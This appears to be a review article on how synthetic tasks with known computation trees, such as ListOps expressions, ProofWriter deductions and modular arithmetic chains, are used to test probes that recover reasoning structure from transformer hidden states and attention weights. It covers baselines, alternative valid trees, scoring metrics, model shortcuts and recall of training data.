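# Synthetic tasks with known computation trees as tests for probes of reasoning structure

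## Computation trees, transformers and probes

Synthetic tasks with known computation trees are artificial problems, such as nested arithmetic, chains of table lookups and rule-based deduction, that a program generates together with the steps leading to each answer. Researchers who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs use these tasks to test probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the numbers inside a larger network. Here, that property is the structure of the network's reasoning, meaning which intermediate results it computed and what it computed each one from.

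A computation tree is a diagram of a calculation in which each node is a result and its children are the results used to compute it. The gold tree is the one that the task's generator or, for some datasets, a human annotator supplies as correct.

### A worked example

Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, introduced a dataset of nested list problems, among them this one:

`[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]`

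An operator applies to everything between it and its closing bracket. MIN takes the smaller of 4 and 7, which is 4. MAX then takes the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0, so the answer is 9.

The root, at the top of the tree, is the MAX node, with the value 9. Its four children are the numbers 2, 9 and 0 and the MIN node, which has two children, 4 and 7. The five numbers written in the expression are the leaves. A node's height is the number of steps on the longest path between it and a leaf, so the leaves have height 0, the MIN node has height 1, and the root has height 2, which is also the depth of the tree. The only intermediate value between the inputs and the answer is the 4 that MIN produces.

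Now put a sum modulo 10 in place of MAX. The operator, written SM, adds up the list and keeps the last digit:

`[SM 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]`

The sum is 2 + 9 + 4 + 0 = 15, so the answer is 5. The tree has the same shape, heights and intermediate value as before, but the answer now depends more on that value. Suppose a network got the inner list wrong and took 7 instead of 4. In the MAX expression, the answer would still be 9, as it would with any digit in that place. In the SM expression, the total would be 18 and the answer 8. A network can therefore solve the MAX expression by picking the largest number in the string and ignoring the brackets and MIN. This is a model shortcut, a way to get the right answer that skips the steps in the gold tree. It fails on the SM expression, where any change in the intermediate value changes the answer.

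### Inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each operator and its opening bracket form one token, the example has nine: `[MAX`, `2`, `9`, `[MIN`, `4`, `7`, `]`, `0` and `]`. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the network as a row of columns, one per token. At the bottom of each column, the token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, each of which adds to it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. With nine tokens and twelve layers, there are 108 hidden states, each typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long.

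A layer has two main parts. One, the feedforward network, transforms each column's vector separately. The other, attention, is the only place where information passes from one column to another. For each position *i* the layer computes a query vector *q*, and for each position *j* a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. In a model that runs from left to right, *j* can be *i* itself or any earlier position. The match between query and key gives a score,

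score(*i*, *j*) = *qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*,

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax then converts the scores for position *i* into positive weights that add up to 1, and position *i* receives the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. These are the attention weights: they measure how strongly one token position draws on another. A layer does all this several times in parallel, in separate heads with their own queries, keys and values, so that different heads can pick up different relations between tokens.

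A transformer could compute the example by following its tree, though a trained network need not work this way. In a low layer, the inner closing bracket would attend heavily to `[MIN`, `4` and `7`, and its hidden state would come to hold the value 4. In a higher layer, the final bracket would attend to `[MAX`, `2`, `9`, `0` and the inner closing bracket, and its hidden state would come to hold 9. The tree would then appear in both the attention weights and the hidden states. Alternatively, the final bracket could attend to all the digits at once and keep the largest.

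There are also too many attention weights to settle the matter by inspecting them. This nine-token expression gives 45 attention weights per head, so a modest model with twelve layers of twelve heads produces 6,480. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* that the language model LLaMA produces millions for an input of 100 tokens.

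### How a probe is trained and scored

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the "linear classifier probe" as a tool for studying a network's intermediate layers, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the general method. A network *f*, trained on its own task, produces representations *f_l*(*x*) of an input *x* at layer *l*. The probe is a separate model *g* that learns to map *f_l*(*x*) to some property *z* from a dataset of inputs labelled with that property. The weights of *f* do not change during probe training. Attention weights can replace hidden states without any other change to the method.

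For the ListOps example, a researcher could generate several thousand expressions of the same form with different digits, run the network on each, and save the hidden state at the inner closing bracket after, say, layer 6. The researcher would label each saved state with the value of the MIN node, which the generator provides, and fit a linear classifier on most of these pairs. For each of the ten digits, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and it predicts the digit with the highest sum. The researcher would then measure its accuracy on the expressions held back from the fitting. Repeating this for every layer shows where in the network the value becomes readable.

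The held-back expressions guard against a probe that has merely memorised its training examples, but the score still needs a baseline for comparison. Belinkov imagines an experiment that yields 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If the two inner digits are random, a probe that always answers 0 is right 19 per cent of the time, because the smaller of two random digits is 0 that often. A probe trained on a network with random weights may well score higher, since the untrained network's states still carry traces of the input. Researchers therefore report such baselines next to the probe's own score, and some add a control task, a matched task with arbitrary labels, to measure how much the probe can learn by itself.

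The classifier is also deliberately linear. Suppose the state at the inner bracket held the digits 4 and 7 and the operator MIN, but no result. A powerful enough probe could work out the minimum itself and so find a value that the network never computed. A simple probe is less able to do this, though the risk remains. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on his own method, Hewitt concedes that a probe answers only a proxy question: whether the network encodes the property in a form that this particular probe can extract. The probe's success also does not show whether the network uses what the probe extracts.

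### Why ordinary text offers no check

Experts can label the syntax or parts of speech in a text, but when a language model answers a science question correctly, nobody knows which steps it took, or whether it took any. Hou and colleagues note that the model may have reasoned its way to the answer or recalled one memorised in training. The explanation that a model writes alongside its answer is not a reliable record of its steps. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLMs Think with DAGs* that such explanations may be incomplete or made up after the fact. So if a probe applied to ordinary text outputs a tree, there is no known correct tree to compare it with. A probe built to output trees will output one for any input, including inputs on which the network did nothing tree-like.

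An artificial task supplies the missing comparison. Its generator computes the value of every node in every expression, can produce as many expressions as needed, and can change one node while keeping the rest fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, finds no widely accepted benchmarks for the field's methods and names synthetic tasks with ground-truth circuits as one way to build them. A circuit here is the set of network parts that carries out a computation, so a known circuit is stronger evidence than a known tree. The task's gold tree gives steps that suffice for the answer, but a network may reach the same answer by other steps. The survey also leaves open whether explanations of a network's mechanism have an objective ground truth.

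### From syntax and arithmetic to reasoning

The use of probes to recover whole trees comes from work on grammar. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for dependency trees, in which each word is linked to the word that governs it. In the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was". "Store" is four links away, although it stands right next to "was" on the page. Hewitt and Manning asked whether distances between hidden states mirror distances in the tree. Their probe is a single matrix *B*, fitted so that for any two words with hidden states *hᵢ* and *hⱼ*

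‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖² ≈ number of links between word *i* and word *j*.

The tree is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. A second matrix, fitted in the same way, predicts each word's distance from the root, which determines the direction of each link.

The gold trees came from the Penn Treebank, a corpus that people had parsed. On hidden states from layer 15 of BERT-large, a transformer that takes in the whole sentence at once, the probe placed 82.5 per cent of the links correctly. On states from a recurrent layer with random weights, it placed 59.8 per cent correctly, and linking each word to the next one gets 48.9 per cent right. The gap is large enough to show that training had put syntactic information into the states. The next-word baseline also shows that nearly half of the gold links follow from word order alone. Word order is a surface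 cue here, a feature of the input that lets a probe guess the tree even if the network has computed nothing.

Later tests found that the probe does rely on this cue. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues broke down the probe's scores on natural text by the distance between linked words and by depth in the tree, and found that both affected accuracy. Average scores over whole corpora had hidden these effects. The team confirmed them with artificial sentences in which the distance between subject and verb varied separately from the depth of nesting. A distance of three words was enough to lower the probe's accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In natural text, on links ten levels down in the tree, the probe did about as well as the raw hidden states with no fitted matrix. Overall, it still found links far more accurately than the baselines.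 Diego-Simón and colleagues also cite *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), in which Maudslay and Cotterell tested syntactic probes on sentences made of nonsense words, as evidence that probe scores can mislead.

A syntax tree is also limited as a model for reasoning because its nodes are words, which have no values. The nodes of an arithmetic tree do have values, and researchers began using arithmetic slightly earlier. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained small networks on fully bracketed sums and differences of whole numbers from −10 to 10. They chose this language because its structure is unambiguous, which is seldom true of natural language. They most closely examined a recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time and updated a single hidden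 state of 15 numbers. It learned to predict the results well, even for expressions longer than any in its training set.

To test how the network reached its answers, Hupkes and colleagues wrote down two procedures it might follow. The recursive one follows the tree, working out each bracket separately and storing unfinished results until they are needed. The cumulative one keeps a running total of the whole expression and flips signs where a minus stands before a bracket. Both give the right answer but produce different intermediate values. Just after the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), for example, the recursive procedure holds the value of the current bracket, −1, while the running total is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Hupkes and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which they called a diagnostic classifier, to each sequence of values. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probes' predictions correlated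 at 0.95 with the running totals and at 0.52 with the values from the tree.

The network solved the task and generalised to longer cases, but for the most part it did not follow the gold tree. The running total was also an imperfect description, fitting poorly where brackets are nested on the right. Testing the tree alone would have given a correlation of 0.52, which is hard to interpret without a rival hypothesis for comparison. The running total works because brackets in sums and differences can be removed by changing signs. Brackets around a minimum cannot be removed this way, which is one reason the choice of operators matters so much in designing these tasks.

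Later work on transformers combined the two lines of research. Hou and colleagues tried to recover reasoning trees from attention weights. Zhong and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Manning's method to hidden states and to reasoning graphs, which are directed graphs without cycles in which, unlike in a tree, one result may feed several later steps. How much a successful match shows in such experiments depends partly on whether the task forces the network to perform the computation. If it doesn't, the network may answer correctly, and the probe may guess the tree, without that computation. The SM expression comes closer to forcing it than the MAX expression does. The significance of a match also depends on whether a probe that has passed its check on brackets and digits still works on text for which nobody has a gold tree.

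## Which tree is the correct one

The gold tree of a ListOps expression records exactly how the brackets group the symbols, what each list evaluates to and what the answer is. It is only a hypothesis about how the network computes that answer, and a match with it is weaker evidence for the hypothesis if other trees would fit equally well.

For some problems, whoever writes the generator must choose a solution method before there is a tree to record. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a study of where language models fail on multi-step problems, defines a computation graph only relative to an algorithm *A* and an input *x*. The nodes are the values that arise when *A* runs on *x*. Each value comes from one basic operation from a fixed list, and links run to it from that operation's arguments. Multiplication has several algorithms, and the study uses the long method taught in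 school, with basic operations such as one-digit multiplication, addition and carrying. For 7 × 49, this method gives 7 × 9 = 63 (write 3, carry 6), then 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, and so 343. Someone who works out 7 × 50 − 7 gets the same answer by way of 350, which is not in that graph.

### Four things called a tree

Researchers use "tree" for at least four different objects, which are easy to confuse because they look so alike in a ListOps expression.

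A *parse* groups symbols into nodes, which are stretches of text such as `[MIN 4 7 ]`. The brackets alone determine the parse, so replacing MIN with MAX doesn't change its shape.

A *dependence graph* links each value to the values that go into it. In computer code it can look quite unlike the parse. Take a program of three lines:

```
a = 2
b = a + 1
print(a * b)
```

The parse puts the three lines side by side, as equal parts of one program. The dependence graph runs from `a` to `b` and from both to the printed result, 6. Zhong and colleagues turned parses into dependence graphs to get reasoning graphs for programming problems. They parsed a reference solution, then linked each statement to the statements that last set the variables it reads, and to any loop or condition around it. Where they found no such link, they linked the statement to the preceding one, so some of their gold links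 reflect this convention rather than a dependence.

A *proof* is a set of facts and rules linked to show that a statement follows from them. One statement can have several proofs, because each only has to be sufficient to establish it.

A *run* of an algorithm adds an order to the steps. In `[SM [MIN 4 7 ] [MAX 1 3 ] ]`, a run must compute both inner lists before the sum, but it may start with MIN, start with MAX or do both at once. To train models on written-out solutions, Dziri and colleagues have to choose one order in which every value comes after the values it depends on.

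Two evaluators can also follow the same tree but compute different intermediate values. *Ordered Memory* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that reads from left to right and keeps unfinished parts on a stack, where the last item in is the first out. Given `[SM 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]`, an ideal evaluator of this kind would hold a running sum of 1, the last digit of 11, after reading the 9. It would set the 1 aside at `[MIN`, find that the inner list is 4, then return to the 1 and add 4 and 0 to get 5. A layer-by-layer evaluator would instead compute all lists of height 1 together, then all lists of height 2. It would have the 4 after one step and the 5 after two, without ever holding a 1. Both evaluators follow the gold tree, but a probe for the running sum would succeed only on the first.

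### Problems with more than one tree

Brackets determine an expression's parse tree, but a network doesn't always have to follow that tree to get the right answer. Computing (1 + 2) + 3 gives 3 as an intermediate result, and computing 1 + (2 + 3) gives 5, but both give 6 in the end. A network given the first expression can therefore compute the second instead.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it made no errors on sums X + Y + Z of numbers from 1 to 10. They then tested whether it adds X and Y first, Y and Z first, X and Z first, or all three at once. They used a form of patching, which replaces part of a network's state with the state from another input. Suppose the network is computing 2 + 3 + 4, and we replace the part of its state thought to hold X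 + Y with the same part from a run on 5 + 1 + 9. If that part does hold X + Y, the answer should change from 9 to 6 + 4 = 10. If it holds Y + Z, the answer should be 2 + 10 = 12.

Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it held only the total. Between those layers, "X and Y first" fitted better than the other two pairings, probably because the network reads from left to right. But no pairing fitted completely, and different inputs fitted different descriptions. "All three at once" fitted perfectly at every layer, but Pîslar and colleagues discount this result as trivial because that description makes no claim about intermediate values.

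There is a similar result in logic. NOT (NOT X AND Y) is equivalent to X OR NOT Y by De Morgan's laws, which push a negation inwards through the brackets. A network can therefore work from the inside out or apply the outer negation early. At layer 10 of a second trained GPT-2, a description that included a quantity found only on the De Morgan route fitted 88 per cent of the 64 possible inputs without error. So it is not safe to assume that a network follows the order the brackets suggest.

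ListOps has the same weakness wherever a list sits inside another with the same operator, unless that operator is MED, the median. `[MAX 2 9 [MAX 4 7 ] ]` gives 9, and so does the flat list `[MAX 2 9 4 7 ]`, which has no inner node. Flattening also works for SM, the sum modulo 10: `[SM 2 9 [SM 4 7 ] ]` and `[SM 2 9 4 7 ]` are both 2. It fails for MED because `[MED 1 2 [MED 3 8 9 ] ]` is 2, but the median of all five digits is 3. Nangia and Bowman designed ListOps to have a single correct parsing strategy, yet they show an expression that a network grouped differently from the gold tree and still answered correctly, because the first three operators were all SM. If the operators of a list and its parent are drawn independently and uniformly from the four, they match a quarter of the time. Three of the four operators allow flattening, so 3 in 16 inner lists, or about 19 per cent, can be flattened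 without changing the answer.

Deduction problems can also have more than one valid tree. Hou and colleagues give an example from ProofWriter, a collection of deduction problems in simple English. Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white. Is Erin white? One route first derives that Erin is rough. Another merges the two rules into "cold people are white" and applies the result to Erin. Both routes use the same premises, but their intermediate steps differ. If the problem also stated that Erin is rough, there would be a shorter proof that doesn't use the fact that she is cold.

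*multiPRover* (Saha, Yadav and Bansal, 2021) uses 100,000 machine-generated questions of this type, each with all its proofs. About 13 per cent have more than one proof. In the test set, the share rises from 7.2 per cent of questions at depth 0 to 23.1 per cent at depth 5, so the problem is worst where the reasoning is longest. The proof graphs contain only the given facts and rules, so the two ways of deriving that Erin is white count as one proof. The share of questions with more than one possible sequence of steps must therefore be even higher.

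### How definitions change the labels

Even when researchers agree on the steps, the labels that a probe learns to predict depend on how they draw and measure the tree. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a ProofWriter problem about whether Fiona is nice. The proof uses "Fiona is green" three times, so it is a reasoning graph, with six nodes. Drawn as a tree, with a copy for every use, it would have ten.

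| Statement about Fiona | Derived from | Longest path to the answer | Shortest path to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | given | 5 | 2 |
| green | cold | 4 | 1 |
| young | green | 3 | 3 |
| smart | green, young | 2 | 2 |
| red | smart | 1 | 1 |
| nice | green, red | 0 | 0 |

"Green" is closer to the answer than "young" when distance is measured by the shortest path, even though "young" is derived from "green". Every statement is further from the answer than any statement derived from it when distance is measured by the longest path, and Zhong and colleagues use the longest path for a similar reason. Dziri and colleagues use both measures but count from the inputs. They use the longest path to count the steps in sequence and the shortest path to estimate how many values an algorithm must hold at once.

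The labels also depend on which end of the tree one counts from. Zhong and colleagues define depth as the longest path in the whole graph minus the node's own longest path to the answer. This equals the height in Fiona's case, but not in `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]`. There, the digits 4 and 7 get depth 0, while 2, 9 and the final 0 get depth 1, the same as the MIN node, because they enter only at the last step. By height, all five digits are at 0 and MIN is at 1. A probe that had learned one set of labels perfectly would make errors on the other.

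ListOps itself comes with a different tree from the one used so far. Nangia and Bowman wanted to test networks that combine two items at a time, so their reference parse is binary. Within each list it branches to the left, adding one item after another to a partial list:

`((((([MAX 2) 9) ((([MIN 4) 7) ])) 0) ])`

Nangia and Bowman avoided right-branching trees because the operator comes first, so a network would have to store the whole list before applying the operator. Converting the example above to a left-branching binary tree turns its two operator nodes into eight. The completed MIN list moves from height 1 to height 3, and the root from 2 to 6. Partial lists such as `([MAX 2) 9)` become nodes, which suits the stack evaluator but not the layer-by-layer one. The much-quoted average tree depth of 9.6 that Nangia and Bowman report for ListOps is the average distance of a token from the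 root of the binary tree. By that measure, the example scores 4.2 with only two operators.

The tree fits the task most loosely in an experiment by Hou and colleagues on finding the *k*-th smallest number in a list. They assign it a one-step tree whose root is the answer and whose leaves are the *k* smallest numbers. For the third smallest of 8, 3, 5, 1 and 9, the leaves are 1, 3 and 5, and the root is 5. But a network could also work in a chain of steps, removing the smallest number twice and then taking the smallest of the rest, or it could count how many others are smaller than each number in the list. The tree also omits the 8 and the 9, though the answer depends on them. If the 8 were a 2, the third smallest number would be 3. So the tree describes a plausible division of the work, first narrowing the list and then choosing, but it is not a full dependence graph.

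### Measuring agreement

Most scores compare two sets, one from the probe and one from the gold tree. If *E* is the set of gold edges (links) and *Ê* the set that the probe predicts, then

precision = |*Ê* ∩ *E*| / |*Ê*|

recall = |*Ê* ∩ *E*| / |*E*|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of predicted edges that are correct, and recall is the share of correct edges that the probe found. F1 is high only if both are high. Node F1 applies the same formulas to nodes to measure whether the probe identified the statements that matter.

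Heights call for another measure, since a probe may get the order of the nodes right without hitting the exact numbers. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings. For *n* nodes without ties, where *dᵢ* is the difference between node *i*'s two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*dᵢ*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for opposite ones. It is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, with nodes of equal height sharing their average rank.

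Fiona's graph has six nodes and seven edges. The table scores three possible outputs from a probe, each of them wrong in some way.

| Predicted graph | Node F1 | Edge precision | Edge recall | Edge F1 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: cold, green, young, smart, red, nice | 1.00 | 5/5 | 5/7 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Same chain with "young" and "smart" swapped | 1.00 | 3/5 | 3/7 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| First chain, plus an edge from "Fiona is kind" to "nice" | 0.92 | 5/6 | 5/7 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

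The plain chain misses every reuse of "green", which is what makes this a graph, and still gets full marks for nodes and order. A single swap lowers the rank correlation by 0.06 and the edge F1 by a third of a point. So a high correlation of heights is weak evidence that a probe has recovered the edges. (The correlations in the table cover only the six gold nodes.)

It also matters how much of the tree a probe receives in advance. Zhong and colleagues give theirs the text of every gold node and ask only for the arrangement. Hou and colleagues first test whether a probe can tell useful statements from useless ones, and then whether it can assign heights to the useful ones. They compute F1 separately for each class and average the results, so that a large class cannot hide failure on a small one. They also rescale the result against *F*₀, the score of the same probe on a network with random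 weights:

(F1 − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀).

Correcting for a baseline of 0.50 turns a raw score of 0.80 into 0.60. Scores for whole trees need a similar correction. Parse F1 counts the stretches of text that both trees treat as a unit. Nangia and Bowman found that random trees score 24.2 out of 100 against the ListOps gold trees, and trees that always branch left, whatever the brackets, score 41.6.

### Scoring when several trees are right

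Scoring a network against a single gold tree can penalise it for using a different but equally valid tree. Shen and colleagues tested their stack network on a logic task, classifying the relation between two expressions built from "and", "or" and "not". Over five runs, its accuracy on expressions longer than any in training was 98 per cent with seven operations and 92 per cent with twelve, give or take about a point. Its parse F1 against the gold trees varied much more, averaging 84.3, give or take 14.4. The runs had learned different groupings for consecutive operations, all of which Shen and colleagues judged valid ways to compute the answer, so the variation in F1 did not show that some runs had learned the task less well.

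An obvious remedy is to compare the predicted tree *T̂* with every tree in the set of valid ones, *V*, and keep the best result:

score(*T̂*) = max F1(*T̂*, *T*) over all *T* in *V*.

Saha and colleagues use a stricter variant for systems that write out proofs. Precision is the share of predicted proofs that exactly match some gold proof, and recall is the share of gold proofs that the system found. A system that gives one correct proof for every question can reach at most 92 per cent recall on their data. Recall over all the gold proofs is reasonable if the aim is to list every proof, but it is the wrong measure for a probe, because a probe reads a single pass through a network, and the network needs only one proof to answer.

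Taking the best match makes a high score by luck more likely as the set of correct trees grows, so the baseline must be allowed to choose from the same set. In extreme cases, the set includes every possible tree. A sum of nine numbers can be bracketed into pairs in 1,430 ways, or more than two million if the numbers may be reordered. All of these are valid, so any binary tree over the nine numbers would get full marks and the test would be uninformative.

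Another option is to score only the inputs to a proof, which are the leaves of its tree. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) evaluates a proof-writing system on EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 expert-constructed proof trees, and acknowledges that the standard scores ignore alternative valid trees. Leaf scores are less affected because valid trees often share the same leaves. Scoring only the leaves works for the two proofs that Erin is white, but not for the shorter proof from an added fact. It also doesn't test the structure between the leaves and the answer.

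The alternative is to use only problems with one tree. Hou and colleagues removed ProofWriter problems with several annotated trees, then dropped every remaining problem whose tree was deeper than one step, about 30 per cent of the data. This makes their labels more reliable but leaves only the problems with the least multi-step reasoning.

A generator can do better because its author controls the operators and can prevent flattening by forbidding a list to have the same operator as its parent. Other rearrangements are still possible. For example, `[MIN 6 [MAX 4 7 ] ]` always equals `[MAX [MIN 6 4 ] [MIN 6 7 ] ]`, whatever the digits. Rearranging a sum around a maximum can change the answer if each sum is reduced to its last digit, since `[SM 5 [MAX 4 7 ] ]` is 2 but `[MAX [SM 5 4 ] [SM 5 7 ] ]` is 9. But a network could still get 2 by keeping the full sums, 9 and 12, and dropping the tens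 digit only after taking the larger. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, if only because one can always add useless steps. A problem has a single tree only relative to a list of permitted operations, like the one in Dziri and colleagues' definition, so any claim of uniqueness should include that list. Where other plausible trees remain, the fairest approach is to score them alongside the gold tree, as Hupkes and colleagues did when they compared the running total with the recursive procedure.

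## How a task can be solved, or its tree read, without the computation

In `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]`, a network can get the answer, 9, by picking the largest digit (a model shortcut), and a probe can recover the gold tree from the brackets (a surface cue). The task and probe scores are then both perfect, even though nothing in the network corresponds to the 4 that MIN produces.

Fixing one of these failures does not fix the other. Replacing MAX with SM blocks the shortcut, but the probe can still read the tree from the brackets. Writing the lists as separate definitions, `a = MIN 4 7` and `b = MAX 2 9 a 0`, removes the brackets, but the network can still pick the largest digit.

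### How often a node matters

Call a node *needed* in a given expression if changing its value to any other value changes the answer. Take an outer list with three random digits and one nested value *v*, all independent and uniform from 0 to 9. In a MAX list, the nested value is needed exactly when it is larger than all three digits. Each digit is smaller than *v* with probability *v*/10, so

P(needed) = (1/10) × Σ (*v*/10)³ = (0³ + 1³ + … + 9³) / 10,000 = 2,025 / 10,000 = 20.25%.

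A network that ignores the nested list and outputs the largest of the other digits is right in the remaining 79.75 per cent of cases. If the nested list is a MIN of two random digits, its value tends to be low, so it is needed only 7.8 per cent of the time and ignoring it gives 92 per cent accuracy. In an SM list the nested value is always needed, and a network that leaves it out is right only when that value is 0, which is 10 per cent of the time if the value is uniformly distributed.

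The word "any" in the definition matters because, if one answer-changing replacement were enough, the nested value in the MAX list would count as needed whenever none of the other digits is a 9, which is 72.9 per cent of cases. In most of those cases, the network could still answer correctly without using it.

A generator can filter for needed nodes cheaply, since it already holds the tree. For each inner node, it overwrites the value with each of the nine other digits, recomputes the nodes above and compares the answers. If any answer stays the same, it discards the expression. `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]` fails, but `[MAX 2 3 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]` passes: inner values from 0 to 3 give 3, higher ones give themselves, and only 4 gives 4. (For their own version of ListOps, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, required only that a problem of depth *K* really needs computation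 to that depth.)

After filtering, the answer to every remaining MAX list is the nested value, so a network can instead learn to ignore the other digits. High answers also become more common. If the nested value was uniformly distributed before filtering, 9 is now the answer in 9³/2,025 = 36 per cent of cases. One remedy is to balance the answers and give each expression a twin whose answer is an outer digit, such as `[MAX 2 3 [MIN 1 7 ] 0 ]`, which is 3. The twin can be solved without the nested value, but a network has to take the inner list into account to distinguish the two expressions.

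A simpler option is to choose operators that need every value, such as SM or a lookup table in which no two inputs share an output, but this makes the task harder. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) relates difficulty to sensitivity, roughly the number of inputs that would change the output if altered one at a time. Transformers can in principle express both addition and multiplication, but they are much better at learning addition, where each output digit has low average sensitivity. Making more nodes necessary tends to raise sensitivity, so a very strict generator may produce a task that the network never learns, and there would then be no learned computation to probe.

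A network may not compute a value even when the answer depends on it. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on problems such as `a=6+2, b=a-3, c=4+b`, with all arithmetic modulo 23. Changing `a` or `b` always changes `c`, so both are needed. When the training problems listed their equations in shuffled order, the network apparently learned to chain the numbers, as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, instead of computing each variable. Chaining fails when a variable follows a minus sign, as in `b=3-a`. On five-step problems with the equations in order, accuracy was 92 per cent with no such equation, 20 per cent with one and 4 per cent with two. Chaining resembles the running total that Hupkes and colleagues found, but lacks the sign changes that made theirs work. A task therefore needs operators that resist regrouping, as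 well as nodes that all affect the answer.

### Recalling pieces of the training data

A network can also solve a task by recalling calculations it saw in training. Dziri and colleagues proposed in 2023 that transformers solve multi-step problems largely by matching pieces of the computation graph to pieces seen in training. They tested multi-digit multiplication, logic-grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to maximise their sum without taking any two that are adjacent. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 puzzles. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on wider or deeper graphs, even when its training examples showed every step.

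To link the successes to recall, Dziri and colleagues searched the training data for fragments of the models' written solutions, each consisting of a node and everything it was derived from. Fragments from correctly solved problems appeared more often than fragments from failed ones. The models also reached correct answers through incorrect steps: for products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3 per cent of the correct answers came with at least one error in the written calculation.

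The errors are good evidence that the written steps did not produce those answers. The fragment counts are weaker evidence because they show only a correlation, and the team had no access to the models' internal states. The comparison is also biased. A fragment that contains an error cannot occur in correct training data, so failed problems would have scored lower even if recall had played no part.

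*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a testable prediction. Its basic task is *t* = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃), where both functions are random tables. If two different pairs (*x*₁, *x*₂) give the same answer whenever the training data show both with the same *x*₃, a learner can treat the pairs as interchangeable and swap one for the other in a new problem. An unseen input is *covered* if such swaps lead from it to a training example. The number of *x*₃ values that the training data show with both swapped pairs measures the strength of the evidence.

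Among covered inputs, accuracy rose steadily with the number of shared contexts. On uncovered inputs it stayed at chance, 1 in 50, but this is weak evidence because no learner could have inferred the table entries they used from the training data. The rise among covered inputs is stronger evidence than the fragment counts, since one can compute coverage before training the network. Random tables leave a network little besides shared contexts to generalise from, so the result may not extend to functions with regularities.

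The same experiments make matching harder to distinguish from computing. In the networks that succeeded, hidden states clustered by the value of *f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), and patching confirmed that the clusters affected the answer. By learning which pairs are interchangeable, the networks had formed the intermediate value that a probe would look for. When *x*₂ also fed directly into *f*₂, which turns the tree into a reasoning graph, the network reached 96 per cent accuracy after very long training, but its states clustered by the intermediate value and *x*₂ together. Chang and colleagues warn that linear probing methods may miss an intermediate value stored in this way, so a failed probe would not show that the network had skipped the step.

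The usual defence against recall is to test on combinations of operations held out from training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, show that this can fail when a held-out combination has the same effect as one used in training. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters, then tested them on new sequences of the same functions. Some functions were ordinary string operations, for which different sequences can have the same effect. For example, sorting a string and then keeping its most frequent letter gives the same result as doing the two in the opposite order. Networks that gave only the final answer scored between 70 and 80 per cent when every test sequence had the same effect as some training sequence, but close to zero when none did.

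With random one-to-one tables, where every value is needed and different sequences almost never have the same overall effect, accuracy on new sequences was exactly zero, even for sequences of two. The same networks were almost perfect on new strings when they had trained on the sequence, so they had probably learned one combined table for each sequence instead of composing the individual tables. Networks trained to write out each intermediate result composed the same tables almost perfectly.

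A generator must therefore check that a held-out combination has a new effect, not just new wording, and it must also check for partial overlaps in effect. Pruthi and colleagues treated two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on as little as 1 per cent of inputs. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the networks still scored 84 per cent on the supposedly separate test set.

These results support Dziri and colleagues for networks trained in the ordinary way to answer directly, but they do not establish a fixed limit on transformers. Bai, Pres and colleagues (*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, 2025) trained a two-layer network with four heads per layer to multiply four-digit numbers. With ordinary training it got fewer than 1 per cent of products right, and a 12-layer network did no better. The same small network reached 100 per cent on unseen problems when its training examples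 initially included the worked steps. The team gradually removed these steps until only the question and answer remained. The network had seen 80,800 of the roughly 80 million possible problems, so it could not have memorised the products.

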